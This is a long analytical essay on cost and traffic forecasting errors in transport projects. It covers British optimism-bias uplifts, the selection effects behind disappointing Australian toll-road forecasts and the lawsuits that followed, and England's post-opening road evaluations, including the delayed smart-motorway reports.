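Kahneman's own example is a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members estimated they would need 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, then tried to recall how long similar teams had taken. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had needed seven to ten years. The expert could think of no reason this team would do better. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later. Kahneman calls the first estimate the inside view, because it starts from the project itself, and the second the outside view, because it starts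 from the record of other projects.

Flyvbjerg's 2004 guidance turned the outside view into a procedure for British transport costs. Suppose planners estimate that a motorway will cost £100 million.

They first choose a reference class, a group of past projects large enough for statistics and similar enough for a fair comparison. For roads, the guidance supplied a class of 172 projects, of which 128 were British and the others Danish, Swedish or American. For rail, it had to rely mainly on foreign experience, because only three of the 46 projects were British.

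Next, the planners look up how far those projects exceeded the budgets that officials had approved. Half the roads overran by 15% or less, and 80% of them by 32% or less. The planners then decide what chance of an overrun they can accept, and read off the uplift:

| Acceptable chance of overrun | Roads | Rail | Bridges and tunnels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 40% | 23% |
| 40% | 24% | 45% | 26% |
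| 30% | 27% | 51% | 34% |
| 20% | 32% | 57% | 55% |
| 10% | 45% | 68% | 83% |

If the planners accept a 50% chance of overrunning, they budget £115 million. For a 20% chance they budget £132 million, and for a 10% chance £145 million. Flyvbjerg advised using the 50% level only for funders who accept a high risk, or who pay for many projects and can use savings on some to cover overruns on others. A sponsor with a single project and no spare money should choose a budget with a lower chance of overrunning.

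The guidance's second example contains an error. It raised a £300 million metro budget to £504 million for an 80% chance of staying within budget, but the 57% uplift for that chance gives £471 million. The £504 million figure matches the uplift for a 90% chance.

Choosing a class requires more judgement. Planners who are free to choose can pick a class with small overruns, and they will often argue that their project is safer than average if allowed to. Flyvbjerg therefore wanted them to reduce an uplift only on firm evidence, preferably from audits of finished projects. The method is also of little use when no similar projects exist, as with an unfamiliar technology, and it cannot predict a result outside the range of past experience.

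### From Treasury evidence to appraisal rules

The British corrections began with a 2002 study of 50 large public projects, which the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald carried out for the Treasury. It found average cost overruns of 44% for standard civil engineering, 66% for non-standard civil engineering and 200% for equipment and software development. For projects with effective risk management, it gave figures of 3%, 6% and 10%. Mott MacDonald published only these figures and not the distributions, so planners could not use them to set a budget with a chosen risk of overrun.

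HM Treasury responded with its *Supplementary Green Book Guidance*, which told officials to adjust estimates of costs, benefits and duration based on past projects and encouraged departments to collect their own data. The Department for Transport then commissioned the 2004 guidance. Flyvbjerg had enough data to produce a standard correction for construction costs, but not for benefits or duration. That left Britain without a standard correction for ridership, the subject of the 210-project study.

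The department did not simply adopt Flyvbjerg's uplifts for the decision to build. British projects pass through three approvals, known as the strategic outline, outline and full business cases, and the department set a different uplift for each. The table shows the uplifts in force in January 2021, as De Reyck and colleagues reported them, beside average overruns from a new study that the department had commissioned:

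| | Strategic outline case | Outline case | Full business case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads, official uplift | 44% | 15% | 3% |
| Roads, average overrun | 48% | 25% | 22% |
| Rail, official uplift | 66% | 18% | 4% |
| Rail, average overrun | 56% | 33% | 30% |
| Bridges and tunnels, official uplift | 66% | 23% | 6% |
| Bridges and tunnels, average overrun | 55% | 32% | 28% |

For roads, and for bridges and tunnels, the first and last official uplifts equal Mott MacDonald's figures for average and well-managed projects. The middle uplift equals Flyvbjerg's 50% level. Flyvbjerg had intended that level for the final decision to build, but the department applied it one stage earlier. By the final decision, the uplift for the £100 million motorway was only £3 million.

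This may weaken the method less than it appears to, because the official uplifts and the measured overruns start from different estimates. The department added its uplift to a figure that already included an allowance for risks the project team had identified, while the new study measured overruns from the basic estimate without any allowance. De Reyck and colleagues thought this might explain the gap. If so, most of the correction at the final stage has to come from the project team's own assessment, even though uplifts are meant to avoid relying on it.

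The new study was Oxford Global Projects' *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020). The consultancy's database includes Flyvbjerg's, so the results extend the earlier work rather than test it independently. The update covered the costs of 355 rail projects, 977 road projects and 117 bridges and tunnels. British road projects differed enough from foreign ones to justify a separate class. Across 202 of them, the average cost overrun was 20%, and 80% overran by 37% or less.

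In the update, ridership on 132 rail projects averaged 25% below forecast, about half the shortfall reported in 2005. This doesn't prove that forecasters had improved, because the sample is different and the new average excludes the highest and lowest 5% of results. The 2005 shortfall is also closer to 40% if the Karlsruhe lines are included. Road traffic averaged 5% below forecast, but 9.5% above it in the 2005 sample, so the direction of the road errors evidently depends on which projects researchers find.

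De Reyck and colleagues reviewed the update for the department and found it rigorous on the whole. Their main practical objection concerned the average overrun, which a few very large overruns pull above the median, the middle result. For railways in the update, the median overrun was 19% and the average was 30%. If a government added 19% to many rail budgets of equal size, each project would have an even chance of staying within its budget, but the whole programme would overspend by about 9%. A funder of many projects should therefore budget for the average overrun, not the median (the 50% level), which Flyvbjerg had suggested for such cases in 2004.

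The reviewers could not reproduce the analysis because the project data were confidential. In the published figures, the uplift for an 80% chance of staying within budget is exactly 17 percentage points higher at the outline case than at the full business case, and 61 points higher at the strategic outline case, for rail, roads, bridges and tunnels, buildings and trains. Oxford Global Projects seems to have applied one general adjustment instead of measuring early estimates for each type of project. Its figures for running costs are even less reliable. One table gives an average overrun of 70% for roads and 1% for rail, while another gives 23% for roads and 70% for rail. An appendix also lists Atlanta's metro as a road. The reviewers repeated the first pair of figures without noting the conflict.

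The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* (2024) set out how sponsors should use the corrections. Any project with a basic cost above £5 million at 2010 prices needs a risk assessment, in which the sponsor lists what could go wrong, estimates the probability and cost of each event, and calculates a range of total costs. Sponsors also calculate an uplift from the reference class and compare the two results. They apply the uplift only in the economic case, the part of an application that weighs benefits against costs, to check whether the project would still be worthwhile if past overruns recurred. They base budgets and contingency funds on the risk assessment. Ridership and other benefits have no standard uplift, and sponsors test how much the result changes under different assumptions.

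The department has since replaced that edition, according to its *TAG unit A1-2 scheme costs* page. It also publishes a workbook of the overrun curves, so sponsors can look up the uplift for any level of risk.

### Have the uplifts worked?

An uplift chosen to give a project an 80% chance of staying within budget is a probability forecast, so an auditor can check its calibration. About 80% of projects with such an uplift should finish within the increased estimate. The uplifts are too high if nearly all do, and too low if only half do. De Reyck and colleagues asked for such a comparison of predicted and actual costs since 2004. Oxford Global Projects had not provided one, and its rail data stopped in 2011, too early to include many large railways planned under the new rules.

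The Department for Transport's *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note* reports that British rail costs rose by only 7% on average with the uplifts and contingencies then in use. This figure comes from 2015 research by De Reyck's group on work by Network Rail, which owns Britain's main railway tracks. Most of Network Rail's projects are small maintenance jobs and improvements, with a median cost of about £650,000 in the database that Oxford Global Projects later examined, so the result may not hold for a new metro. A low average can also hide large errors in both directions.

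Most of the other evidence comes from outside transport. In a study of 420 Turkish building projects, researchers calculated uplifts from three quarters of the projects and tested them on the rest. The uplifts made cost estimates more accurate, though how much depended on the measure of error. In a study of 56 construction projects, reference class forecasting beat two standard methods and worked best when the class contained only projects by the same company. But researchers who studied 65 chemical projects considered the method suitable only for large, similar projects.

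Oxford Global Projects also cited studies of British offshore wind farms in which increasing a project's budget made it more likely to stay within budget. Almost any increase would have this effect, so a useful test has to penalise estimates that are too high as well as those that are too low. Money reserved for one project is not available for another.

There is less evidence on whether sponsors adapt to the uplifts. Flyvbjerg warned in 2004 that project teams tend to spend whatever budget they have, so a generous uplift could weaken cost control. The department now keeps the uplift out of the budget, which removes the temptation to spend it. This also lets a sponsor pass the economic test with a cautious estimate and then receive a budget based on a more hopeful one.

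A sponsor could also lower the basic estimate to offset the expected uplift. If officials are going to add 40%, a sponsor can submit an estimate of £71 million and still end up with about £100 million. Later audits would then find larger overruns, and the official uplifts would have to rise. The road uplift for an 80% chance of staying within budget rose from 32% in the 2004 data to 37% for British roads in the update, but this isn't evidence of gaming, because Oxford Global Projects removed contingency allowances from the original estimates, which by itself makes overruns look larger.

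In 2013 the Infrastructure Risk Group published six case studies, including Heathrow Airport and London's Crossrail railway, which are the best sign that the old incentives survived. According to the department's summary, sponsors still underestimated costs to secure approval, and the difficulty of getting extra money released encouraged them to hold excessive contingency funds. The same system could therefore produce low estimates before approval and padded budgets afterwards.

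Uplifts can also treat careful sponsors unfairly. A sponsor who has already allowed for likely problems gets the same percentage uplift as one who has ignored them, so the careful sponsor's project looks more expensive. TransportXtra's *Rethink optimism bias, say actuaries* (2017) reports a similar objection from the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, which told the National Infrastructure Commission that "massive contingency allowances" distort comparisons between projects. Flyvbjerg had foreseen part of this problem and allowed reductions for sponsors who could prove they had already priced in the risks, but optimistic sponsors can argue for those reductions too.

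In the Department for Transport's *Transport Appraisal Review* (2026), a panel judged the British methods for valuing benefits to be state of the art but found that project costs received "relatively little attention". The panel called for challenging cost estimates more rigorously and formally evaluating costs and long-run results after projects are finished.

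## Toll roads: chosen forecasts, failed bids and lawsuits

When a government offers a private toll road, several companies forecast its traffic, and the company with the highest forecast often wins. An audit then scores only the winner's forecast, which can make forecasters look biased even if they are not. This selection effect is therefore an alternative to optimism and strategic misrepresentation as an explanation for traffic that falls short of the forecast.

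### How a high forecast wins

Governments usually award these roads as concessions, which give a company the right to build a road, run it and keep the tolls for several decades. Groups of builders, banks and investors bid for the concession, for example by offering the government a payment. If the toll is $4, a bidder who expects 50,000 vehicles a day forecasts $73 million a year in tolls, and one who expects 100,000 forecasts $146 million. The second bidder can borrow more and offer the government more, and nobody can check either forecast against actual traffic until the road opens.

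The people who prepare a bid may also lose little if it proves too high. In his presentation *Travel Demand Forecasts*, Robert Bain, a consultant who began auditing toll roads at the credit-rating agency Standard & Poor's, lists 17 causes of Australia's toll-road failures. Builders and investment banks led the bids, then sold the shares to outside investors. Traffic consultants earned large success fees if their client won. Some consortia reduced the independent traffic auditor's role or had no such auditor. Governments wanted the largest possible payment up front.

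### Audits worldwide and in Australia

Bain compared forecast and actual traffic on 104 toll roads worldwide. On average, traffic was 77% of forecast, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points. The results roughly followed a normal distribution, which implies that about one road in five reached its forecast. In Flyvbjerg's sample of 183 roads, by contrast, traffic averaged 9.5% above forecast.

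Critics replied that first-year results were misleading because accuracy always improves later. Bain had checked this in 2003 and found no systematic improvement, but had too little data to conclude much.

Australian results were worse. In a small sample that Li and Hensher published in 2010, traffic averaged 45% below forecast. Bain describes eight Australian roads, including Melbourne's CityLink, which took seven years to reach its forecast. Six of the eight later sold for less than they cost to build. The table uses Bain's figures, except those for Clem7, which come from InfraPPP World's *AECOM settles lawsuit over Australian toll road*.

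| Road | Cost (A$) | Later sale price (A$) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross City Tunnel, Sydney | over 1 billion | 700 million, then 475 million |
| Lane Cove Tunnel, Sydney | over 1.1 billion | 630 million |
| EastLink, Melbourne | over 2.5 billion | 2.2 billion |
| Clem7 tunnel, Brisbane | 3 billion | 618 million |
| Go Between Bridge, Brisbane | 370 million | 112 million (50-year rights) |
| Airport Link, Brisbane | 4.8 billion | 2 billion |

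Brisbane's council insisted that traffic on the Go Between Bridge was above forecast, but Bain thinks someone had revised the forecasts. An outsider cannot settle such a dispute without an archive of the original forecasts.

The forecasting firm Steer responded to the Standard & Poor's research by auditing its own forecasts. Its *How accurate are toll road forecasts?* reports that most of them were within 5% of actual traffic and showed no obvious bias. But seven of the roads were British "shadow toll" roads, where the government pays the operator for each vehicle and drivers pay nothing, so the forecasters did not have to predict how many drivers would avoid a toll. Steer also preferred to count traffic after it had settled down. Client confidentiality prevented the firm from naming the roads, so outsiders can't check whether the result is right.

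### Why honest forecasts can disappoint

Suppose a new road will carry 50,000 vehicles a day, and four bidders forecast its traffic honestly, with no tendency to guess high or low. Their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 30%, so about two thirds of such forecasts fall between 35,000 and 65,000. The government picks the highest forecast.

The highest of four draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. The winning forecast therefore averages roughly 65,400 vehicles, about 31% too high (1.03 × 30%). Actual traffic of 50,000 is 76% of that. An auditor who saw only winning forecasts would find a 24% shortfall and might suspect the forecasters of slanting them, even though the average of all four bids is correct.

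More competition makes the shortfall larger. Traffic comes to 86% of the average winning forecast with two bidders and 70% with eight.

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, proved a more general result. Even if forecasts are unbiased across all proposals, they overestimate the value of approved projects on average. Officials are more likely to approve a project when its forecast value is high, so among projects of equal true value, those with overestimates are more likely to go ahead. This happens even if the forecast only influences the decision rather than determining it. Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win and overpay.

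A stricter test for approval makes the bias worse, because a project needs a larger error in its favour to pass. If British officials add the same percentage uplift to every project's cost and still fund the same number, they will choose the same projects. The uplift can make the total budget more accurate, but it improves the choice of projects only if it differs between groups with different known biases.

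To see how large the effect could be, Eliasson and Fosgerau took 461 road and rail proposals for Sweden's 2010–2021 transport plan. They treated the recorded costs and benefits as true, added random errors and selected the 100 proposals with the highest forecast ratio of benefits to costs. Errors with a standard deviation of 30% made the selected projects' benefits look about 15% too high, and errors with a standard deviation of 50% made them look about 30% too high. The selected projects were still much better than a random choice, so inaccurate forecasts can be useful for ranking projects.

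Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that deception occurs and concluded that they had refuted only Flyvbjerg's argument for it. That seems right. If a benefit estimate is 30% too high, actual benefits fall 23% short of it, the same as Bain's worldwide average shortfall. But Flyvbjerg's typical rail forecast was 106% too high, far more than the error in either simulation.

Selection alone also doesn't easily explain the Australian results. With four bidders, honest errors would need a standard deviation of about 80% to produce a 45% shortfall, and investors would have little reason to pay for forecasts that unreliable.

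The four-bidder example fits the worldwide average well, but this is weak evidence because the 30% spread is an assumption. The example also predicts too little variation between roads, with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, half what Bain found. Errors that all bidders share, such as a wrong economic forecast, could account for the rest of the variation.

### Telling selection from optimism or deception

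The forecasts in losing bids would be the best evidence of whether selection explains the errors. If it is the whole explanation, the average of all the bids should be about right, but if the whole industry is optimistic or dishonest, the losing forecasts should be too high as well. Bidders rarely publish losing forecasts, but Bain says the runners-up's forecasts in Australia were bunched around half the winning forecast. Since traffic averaged 45% below the winning forecasts, the runners-up may have been close to the truth. This would point to selection, although it wouldn't show whether the winners had made honest mistakes. Bain gives no figures for individual roads.

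Eliasson and Fosgerau offer a test that needs data only from completed projects. If forecast errors are independent of a project's true value, selecting projects by their forecasts should produce the largest overestimates among the projects that turn out worst, because a poor project needs a large overestimate to win approval. But an unusually low traffic count would also make a road look poor and its forecast look too high, so this pattern would not prove that selection caused the overestimates.

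Comparing tenders with few and many bidders is less helpful for separating selection from exaggeration. With more bidders, selection should produce larger shortfalls, but each bidder also has more reason to exaggerate.

An auditor can tell optimism from deception only by knowing what the forecasters believed at the time. Emails and earlier drafts can show this, and lawsuits made some of these documents public.

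### The Australian lawsuits

Clem7 opened in Brisbane in 2010. The engineering firm AECOM had forecast about 100,000 vehicles a day after 18 months, but traffic averaged 24,000 in the first six months of tolls, according to The Construction Index's *Aecom sued* (2012). The owner, RiverCity Motorway, had raised about A$700 million from shareholders and A$1.4 billion from banks. It collapsed in February 2011.

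Three groups sued AECOM in May 2012: the receivers trying to recover the company's losses, one of the lending banks, and a group of shareholders. Business News Australia's *Traffic forecasters sued for Clem7 numbers* put the receivers' claim at A$2 billion. AECOM settled with the receivers and the bank in August 2015. It paid creditors $197 million, according to Infrastructure Investor's *AECOM settles Australia toll road lawsuit* (2015).

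In *Hopkins v AECOM Australia Pty Ltd (No 5)* (Federal Court of Australia, 2015), the shareholders alleged that the prospectus should have disclosed that AECOM had earlier produced forecasts about 50% lower for Brisbane City Council, and that up to A$1 million of its A$2.5 million fee depended on winning the concession. AECOM had also prepared a more cautious forecast for the banks, but the prospectus included only the higher one for shareholders.

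An AECOM forecaster's email from July 2006 is the closest to direct evidence of how the forecast grew. In the email, quoted in the Federal Court of Australia's *Hopkins v AECOM Australia Pty Ltd (No 7)* (2016), the forecaster wrote that perhaps 20 key assumptions went into the forecast. The forecaster had seen each one "pushed to the most favourable position for the revenue", though still within the plausible range, and described the chance of all of them turning out that way as "possible but low". If five independent assumptions each had a one-in-three chance of proving so favourable, the chance of all five doing so would be 1 in 243.

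Each assumption was defensible alone, but the combination was not a sensible central forecast. The error was neither ordinary random error nor outright invention. AECOM denied believing that its forecast was unlikely to come true, and the judge said the email might be open to more than one interpretation. Removing the pressure from bidders would not necessarily have produced an accurate forecast. If the earlier council forecast was about 50% lower, as the shareholders alleged, it was still roughly double the actual traffic.

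AECOM tried to share the liability by bringing claims against two RiverCity companies and eight other parties, including the builders, a bank, a law firm and the institute that it said had forecast population and employment.

The shareholders' case settled after six mediations, without a trial. In *Hopkins v AECOM Australia Pty Ltd (No 8)* (2016), the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement of A$121 million for 696 investors. The settlement involved no admission of liability, according to *Settlement of the Rivercity class action*, a page by the investors' lawyers, Maurice Blackburn. Legal costs were A$19.2 million. The company that financed the case expected revenue of about A$40 million, according to FIIG's *IMF announces major win on Rivercity class action* (2016). That left the investors roughly A$60 million to A$80 million, depending on how much those two sums overlap.

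Sydney's Lane Cove Tunnel led to an earlier suit. AMP Capital Investors had put A$80 million of pension funds' money into the tunnel, and in 2009 it sued two consultancies, Parsons Brinckerhoff and Booz Allen Hamilton. Saulwick (2012), in *Compensation court fight shines a light on toll road pitfalls*, reports that Parsons Brinckerhoff had forecast 187,700 vehicles a day by 2011, and that Booz's "downside case" was 149,900. In 2012 just over 70,000 vehicles a day used the tunnel, less than half of Booz's downside case.

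Parsons Brinckerhoff said that an investment bank had told it to model only the busiest hours and multiply the result to estimate traffic for the rest of the day. This can greatly exaggerate demand, because a tunnel that saves time in rush hour may save little at noon. ENR's *Arup Settles $1.7B Australia Toll Road Revenue Forecast Suit* says Arup settled for $121 million in 2016. The Clem7 shareholder settlement was for the same amount in the same year, so the article may have confused the two cases.

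The Airport Link suit did reach trial. Receivers claimed A$2.2 billion from the engineering firm Arup after traffic was two-thirds below the firm's forecast. Global Construction Review's *Arup settles Australian lawsuit over “utterly absurd” traffic forecasts* reports that the model treated the toll route as cheaper because drivers paid electronically. Under cross-examination, Arup's former lead forecaster agreed that this was "totally and utterly absurd". Arup then settled for an undisclosed sum, which the Australian press put at more than $100 million. ENR reports that the receivers preferred a settlement because a judgment might have bankrupted the firm before it could pay.

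### Better forecasts or safer wording

Forecasters' businesses changed more visibly than their accuracy. AECOM reportedly stopped forecasting traffic for Australian toll roads, and a design executive told ENR that forecasting might become uninsurable. If careful firms leave the market along with careless ones, the remaining forecasts may be no better.

New South Wales moved some of the early risk away from private investors. It began WestConnex, Sydney's next large toll-road scheme, through a state-owned company and sold a majority stake in 2018, when drivers were already paying tolls on the first section. Buyers could then count some of the traffic but still had to forecast it for the unfinished parts. What lenders changed is less clear. Raymond Tillman, a forecasting consultant, told ENR that the lawsuits had sped up the move to examine forecasts more closely, but that "it was happening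 anyway".

Tillman also suggested that a "more clever" analyst could have avoided Arup's fate by presenting the error as flawed judgement, which is part of the business, instead of relying on obviously wrong methods. The law encourages this, because the Clem7 shareholders had to show that the forecast was misleading or lacked reasonable grounds, not merely that it was wrong. This requirement protects an honest forecaster who wins through the selection effect, but it also rewards disclaimers, which Bain says Australian consultants already used extensively.

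Ranges would be a useful form of hedging, because an auditor can check their calibration but cannot score a disclaimer saying that traffic may differ. Bain's research suggests that a 90% range for a local traffic forecast should be about ±7.5% multiplied by the square root of the number of years ahead, or about ±41% after 30 years. One consultant's cautious case for an Australian toll road, which traffic supposedly had a 90% chance of reaching, was only 10% below the main forecast after 30 years.

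The lawsuits probably discouraged the worst methods and encouraged more defensive wording, but nobody has shown that they made forecasts more accurate. All three disputed forecasts predate the first suit, so their errors can't be used to judge whether lawsuits deter bad forecasting. The threat of being sued may also be weaker than the settlements suggest. AECOM's Australian company had net assets of about A$166 million, yet its chief counsel said that settling with Clem7's receivers and the bank had not harmed its finances, presumably because insurers or the parent company paid.

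## England's evaluations of roads after opening

It took lawsuits to reveal how forecasters arrived at their numbers for Australia's toll roads. In England, the body that runs the motorways and main trunk roads has compared its forecasts with results since 2002. It publishes the comparisons, though some have come out years late.

National Highways, a government-owned company, evaluates road schemes in England after they open. It was the Highways Agency until 2015, and then Highways England. Its programme, called post-opening project evaluation (POPE), used to cover every scheme costing more than £10 million. It now covers every scheme that the government names in its road investment strategies.

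Hyperion Infrastructure Consultancy's *Reviewing Highways England's evaluation of its capital investment programme's benefits* (2020) was written for the Office of Rail and Road, which regulates Highways England. Outside consultants carried out the evaluations until 2017, when Highways England set up its own group of ten people. Hyperion also interviewed other public bodies, including Transport for London and the National Health Service, and found that none had such a well-established, standard evaluation process.

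### From baseline to value for money

National Highways' *Major Enhancements evaluation approach* (2026) describes the current method. The agency's *M25 junctions 23 to 27 all lane running five-year post-opening project evaluation* applies an earlier version to 16 miles of motorway north of London. In 2014, the agency turned that stretch's hard shoulder (the strip where drivers stop if they break down) into a fourth lane.

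Analysts start with a baseline from before construction. Sensors in the road count vehicles, satellite-navigation data give journey times, and police records show how many collisions caused injuries. The traffic counts come from a month when holidays and seasons have little effect. On the M25, the baseline year was 2012.

The analysts then take the traffic forecasts from the appraisal, the calculation of costs and benefits that supported the decision to build. These forecasts cover traffic with and without the scheme, but usually only for the opening year and a year about 15 years later. The analysts therefore draw a straight line between the forecasts for those two years to get a forecast for the year of their count.

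Next they estimate what would have happened without the scheme, known as the counterfactual. For traffic, they assume that the road would have followed the trend on similar roads in the region. Between 2012 and 2019 traffic rose by 22% on this part of the M25, and by 12% in Hertfordshire and 17% in Essex, the two counties it crosses. For every 100,000 vehicles a day that the road carried in 2012, it carried 122,000 in 2019, and would have carried about 112,000 to 117,000 without the extra lane. On that assumption, the lane accounts for about 5,000 to 10,000 of the 22,000 extra vehicles. Even this estimate may be too high, because a wider motorway can attract drivers from the roads used for comparison.

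The analysts cannot measure speeds on a road layout that no longer exists, so they estimate journey times on it by putting the assumed traffic into standard formulas that relate traffic to speed. For collisions, they adjust the earlier record for the long national decline and calculate a range, because the number of collisions varies a good deal by chance.

Evaluators can now compare the forecasts with the results. Suppose an appraisal forecast 100,000 vehicles a day without a scheme and 110,000 with it, and evaluators later estimate 90,000 without it and 99,000 with it. Traffic on the finished road was 10% below forecast because the forecasters overestimated general traffic growth, but they correctly predicted that the scheme would raise traffic by 10%.

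Finally, the analysts revise the scheme's value for money. They multiply the time saved per journey by the number of vehicles and convert the hours into pounds. They count the full saving for drivers who already used the road and half for new drivers, because some new drivers would have switched for a much smaller saving and others only just found it worthwhile. They then extend these benefits over 60 years, add the value of avoided collisions and other effects, and divide the total by the scheme's cost. The Department for Transport sorts the results into six categories, from "very poor" to "very high".

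The extension to 60 years relies heavily on judgement. Analysts can assume that the savings will grow with traffic, hold them constant, or adjust the original forecast according to how much of the expected early benefit has appeared. A decision tree determines which method they use. The published value for money is therefore a new forecast based on a few years of evidence, much like the American transit auditors' projections of future ridership.

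Like the later American audits, POPE compares costs with an estimate from just before construction, so it misses any earlier increase.

On the M25, the agency built the lane under budget. Injury collisions rose by less than traffic did, but the resulting fall in the collision rate was not statistically significant. Journey times stayed about the same or got slightly longer. National Highways argued that three lanes would have been even slower, but concluded that the scheme was not on track to deliver the forecast value for money.

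### Two changes to the method

For most of POPE's history, each scheme had one study a year after opening and another after five years. National Highways has since moved to a single study after three years. One year often gave too little data, especially on collisions, and five years was a long time to wait for results. The agency considers three years the minimum adequate period for collisions. The new timing is a sensible compromise, but there is no longer a second study to show whether early results lasted, and new results are harder to compare with old ones.

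The other change was the use of a counterfactual. Evaluations before 2023 only compared journey times before and after opening, and those before 2024 did the same for traffic, with a commentary on wider trends. The agency had introduced a counterfactual for collisions earlier. Highways England's *Post Opening Project Evaluation of Major Schemes* (2019) reports that across 81 schemes, mostly evaluated without a counterfactual, the safety benefits were worth 14% more than forecast. In 31 schemes with one, collisions on the improved roads and those around them fell by about 132 a year in total, compared with a forecast fall of 443. The samples differ, so the method may not explain the whole gap. But British roads were becoming safer anyway, and a before-and-after comparison counts that improvement as a benefit of the scheme.

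### What the overviews found

Every few years the agency combines the individual studies. Highways England's *Post Opening Project Evaluation (POPE) of Major Schemes* (2015) covered 81 schemes, most of which had opened between 2002 and 2012. It counted a traffic forecast as accurate if actual traffic was within 15% of it. This test is demanding because the 15% figure comes from official guidance on how closely a model should match existing traffic.

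| Type of scheme | Number | Traffic within 15% of forecast | Traffic below forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass, old and new roads combined | 30 | 67% | 43% |
| Widening | 24 | 54% | 83% |
| Junction improvement | 22 | 59% | 64% |
| Upgrade to motorway | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Smart motorway | 1 | 100% | 100% |

The summary gives the success rate as 68%, but the detailed analysis lists 30 of the 81 schemes as misses, which makes the rate 63%. About four in five forecasts were accurate to within 25%. The English record looks better than Flyvbjerg's international sample, where half of the road forecasts missed by more than 20%. However, the two studies counted traffic at different times after opening.

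Bypass forecasts were accurate for total traffic but poor at predicting how it would divide between the new road and the old one. Only 53% of forecasts for the new road alone were within 15% of actual traffic, and only 21% of those for the old road were. The old-road forecasts would have mattered most to a town that wanted a bypass to take traffic off its high street.

In 22 of the 30 misses, traffic was lower than forecast, and overestimated background growth contributed to 17 of these. A national forecast from 1989 predicted that traffic would grow by 40% between 1996 and 2013, and its 1997 successor predicted 32%, but traffic grew by only 13%. Many of the schemes relied on one of these forecasts, so much of the error across the 81 evaluations comes from the same mistake, and they are not independent tests of the forecasters' skill. In most schemes with enough data, the forecasts with and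 without the scheme were wrong by similar percentages, as in the example of the road that carried 99,000 vehicles.

The 2015 overview also grouped the schemes by the date of their appraisal:

| Appraisal date | Schemes | Average difference from forecast | Standard deviation, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–1994 | 12 | +14% | 23 |
| 1995–1999 | 9 | −13% | 24 |
| 2000–2004 | 26 | −1% | 16 |
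| 2005–2009 | 36 | −11% | 12 |

The spread halved, and the bias disappeared but later returned. Highways England credited better models and guidance for the narrower spread, and blamed the 2008 recession for the later shortfall. But part of the narrowing could be due to a shorter gap between appraisal and opening, as with the American opening-year forecasts. Nearly all the schemes opened after 2002, so those appraised in the early 1990s opened eight years or more after their appraisals, while the latest group opened only a few years after theirs.

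The 2019 overview drew on 85 evaluations, many of them the same ones. Of the traffic forecasts for the finished road, 59% were within 15% of actual traffic, but the overview did not break this figure down by type of scheme. Journey-time benefits came to £23 billion over the schemes' lifetimes, about 30% below the forecast £32.7 billion. This was probably because there were fewer drivers than forecast, since drivers were saving about as many minutes as expected where Highways England could check. The average forecast cost and the average actual cost were both £124 million per scheme, but fewer than half of the schemes came within 15% of their estimates.

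The overviews also include a much more flattering measure, the share of their own objectives that the schemes achieved, which was 93% in 2015 and 90% in 2019. Most objectives were as vague as "to improve journey times", and the 2015 overview acknowledges that saving a few seconds would be enough. Despite the high overall rates, the share of schemes on course to meet their landscape objectives fell from 93% in the 2010 overview to 84% in 2013 and 80% in 2015.

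Highways England said it had used the findings to improve its traffic models and its research on cost estimates. Fewer people outside the company seem to have used them. Hyperion invited more than 60 organisations to answer a survey about the reports, and eight replied. Five of them knew that the reports existed, and one had used a report.

### The smart-motorway reports

The reports drew more attention when the agency evaluated smart motorways, which use electronic signs and variable speed limits to carry more traffic. Some keep the hard shoulder, but others open it to traffic, either at busy times or permanently, as on the M25 scheme, so a driver who breaks down may have to stop in a live lane.

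The first dispute came in 2021, when Members of Parliament (MPs) asked the roads minister, Baroness Vere, for unpublished evaluations. She promised them in about two weeks. According to Transport Network's *Govt altered smart motorway evaluations while MPs waited*, her officials then spent weeks asking the agency for changes. One email relayed thanks from the minister's office for a foreword that was "better pitched". The department first said that ministerial sign-off was standard, but later admitted that it was "a ministerial prerogative".

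The emails are mostly about forewords, and at least one request was reasonable. An official asked whether the claim that every scheme was at least partly meeting its objectives was consistent with the finding that journeys had become slower. But the agency had not released the earlier drafts, so outsiders could not see what else had changed.

One of those reports covered the M1 between junctions 10 and 13, where slower journeys were on course to cost the economy about £225 million. The appraisal had forecast a benefit of £1 billion. The evaluation described the value of journey times as a poor measure in this case and argued instead that the old road could not have coped with the extra traffic. That may be right, but it would be more convincing if the agency had settled how to estimate the old road's performance before seeing the result.

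Ministers should not have been deciding any of this under the rules that Hyperion had described a year earlier. The department used to approve each report, but under the new process the agency's own chief analyst and executives would approve it and only show the department the finished study before publication. For reports published since 2017, the average delay after completion had been 27 months, and Hyperion expected the new process to shorten it considerably.

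The Office of Rail and Road (ORR) had said that nine evaluations of smart motorways were due in 2022, according to Highways News' *Campaigners call on DfT to release smart motorway impact reports*. In October 2025 the journalist Chris Ames revealed that National Highways was holding unpublished reports, some dating back to 2022, and the AA, a motoring organisation, called on ministers to release them (Stonham, 2025, *'Publish missing NH POPE Smart Motorway evaluations' DfT urged*).

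That November an MP asked for the reports and the dates when the agency had finished, checked and published each one. The minister, Simon Lightwood, gave no dates but replied that the reports were "complex and detailed" and that it was right to "fully assure them before publication" (Parallel Parliament, *Motorways*, 2025). In December he added that his officials were also checking the "quality of collective findings" (Parallel Parliament, *Roads*, 2025).

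Checking is a good reason to delay a report by some months, but it only weakly explains the delay to a report like the M25 evaluation, which has a foreword dated September 2023 and uses traffic counts from 2019. Individual reports also do not need to be held back for an overall assessment of the group.

National Highways published 16 reports on smart motorway schemes on 5 February 2026. Eleven were five-year studies, and ORR's *Annual assessment of National Highways' performance* found that eight of those schemes were not on track to deliver the promised value for money. Six of the 11 were falling short on journey times. Safety results were better, with ten of the 12 schemes that had at least three years of data delivering the expected improvement and two partly delivering it. ORR also found that ordinary road schemes in eight recent five-year studies were generally falling short on value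 for money, so the problem is not limited to smart motorways.

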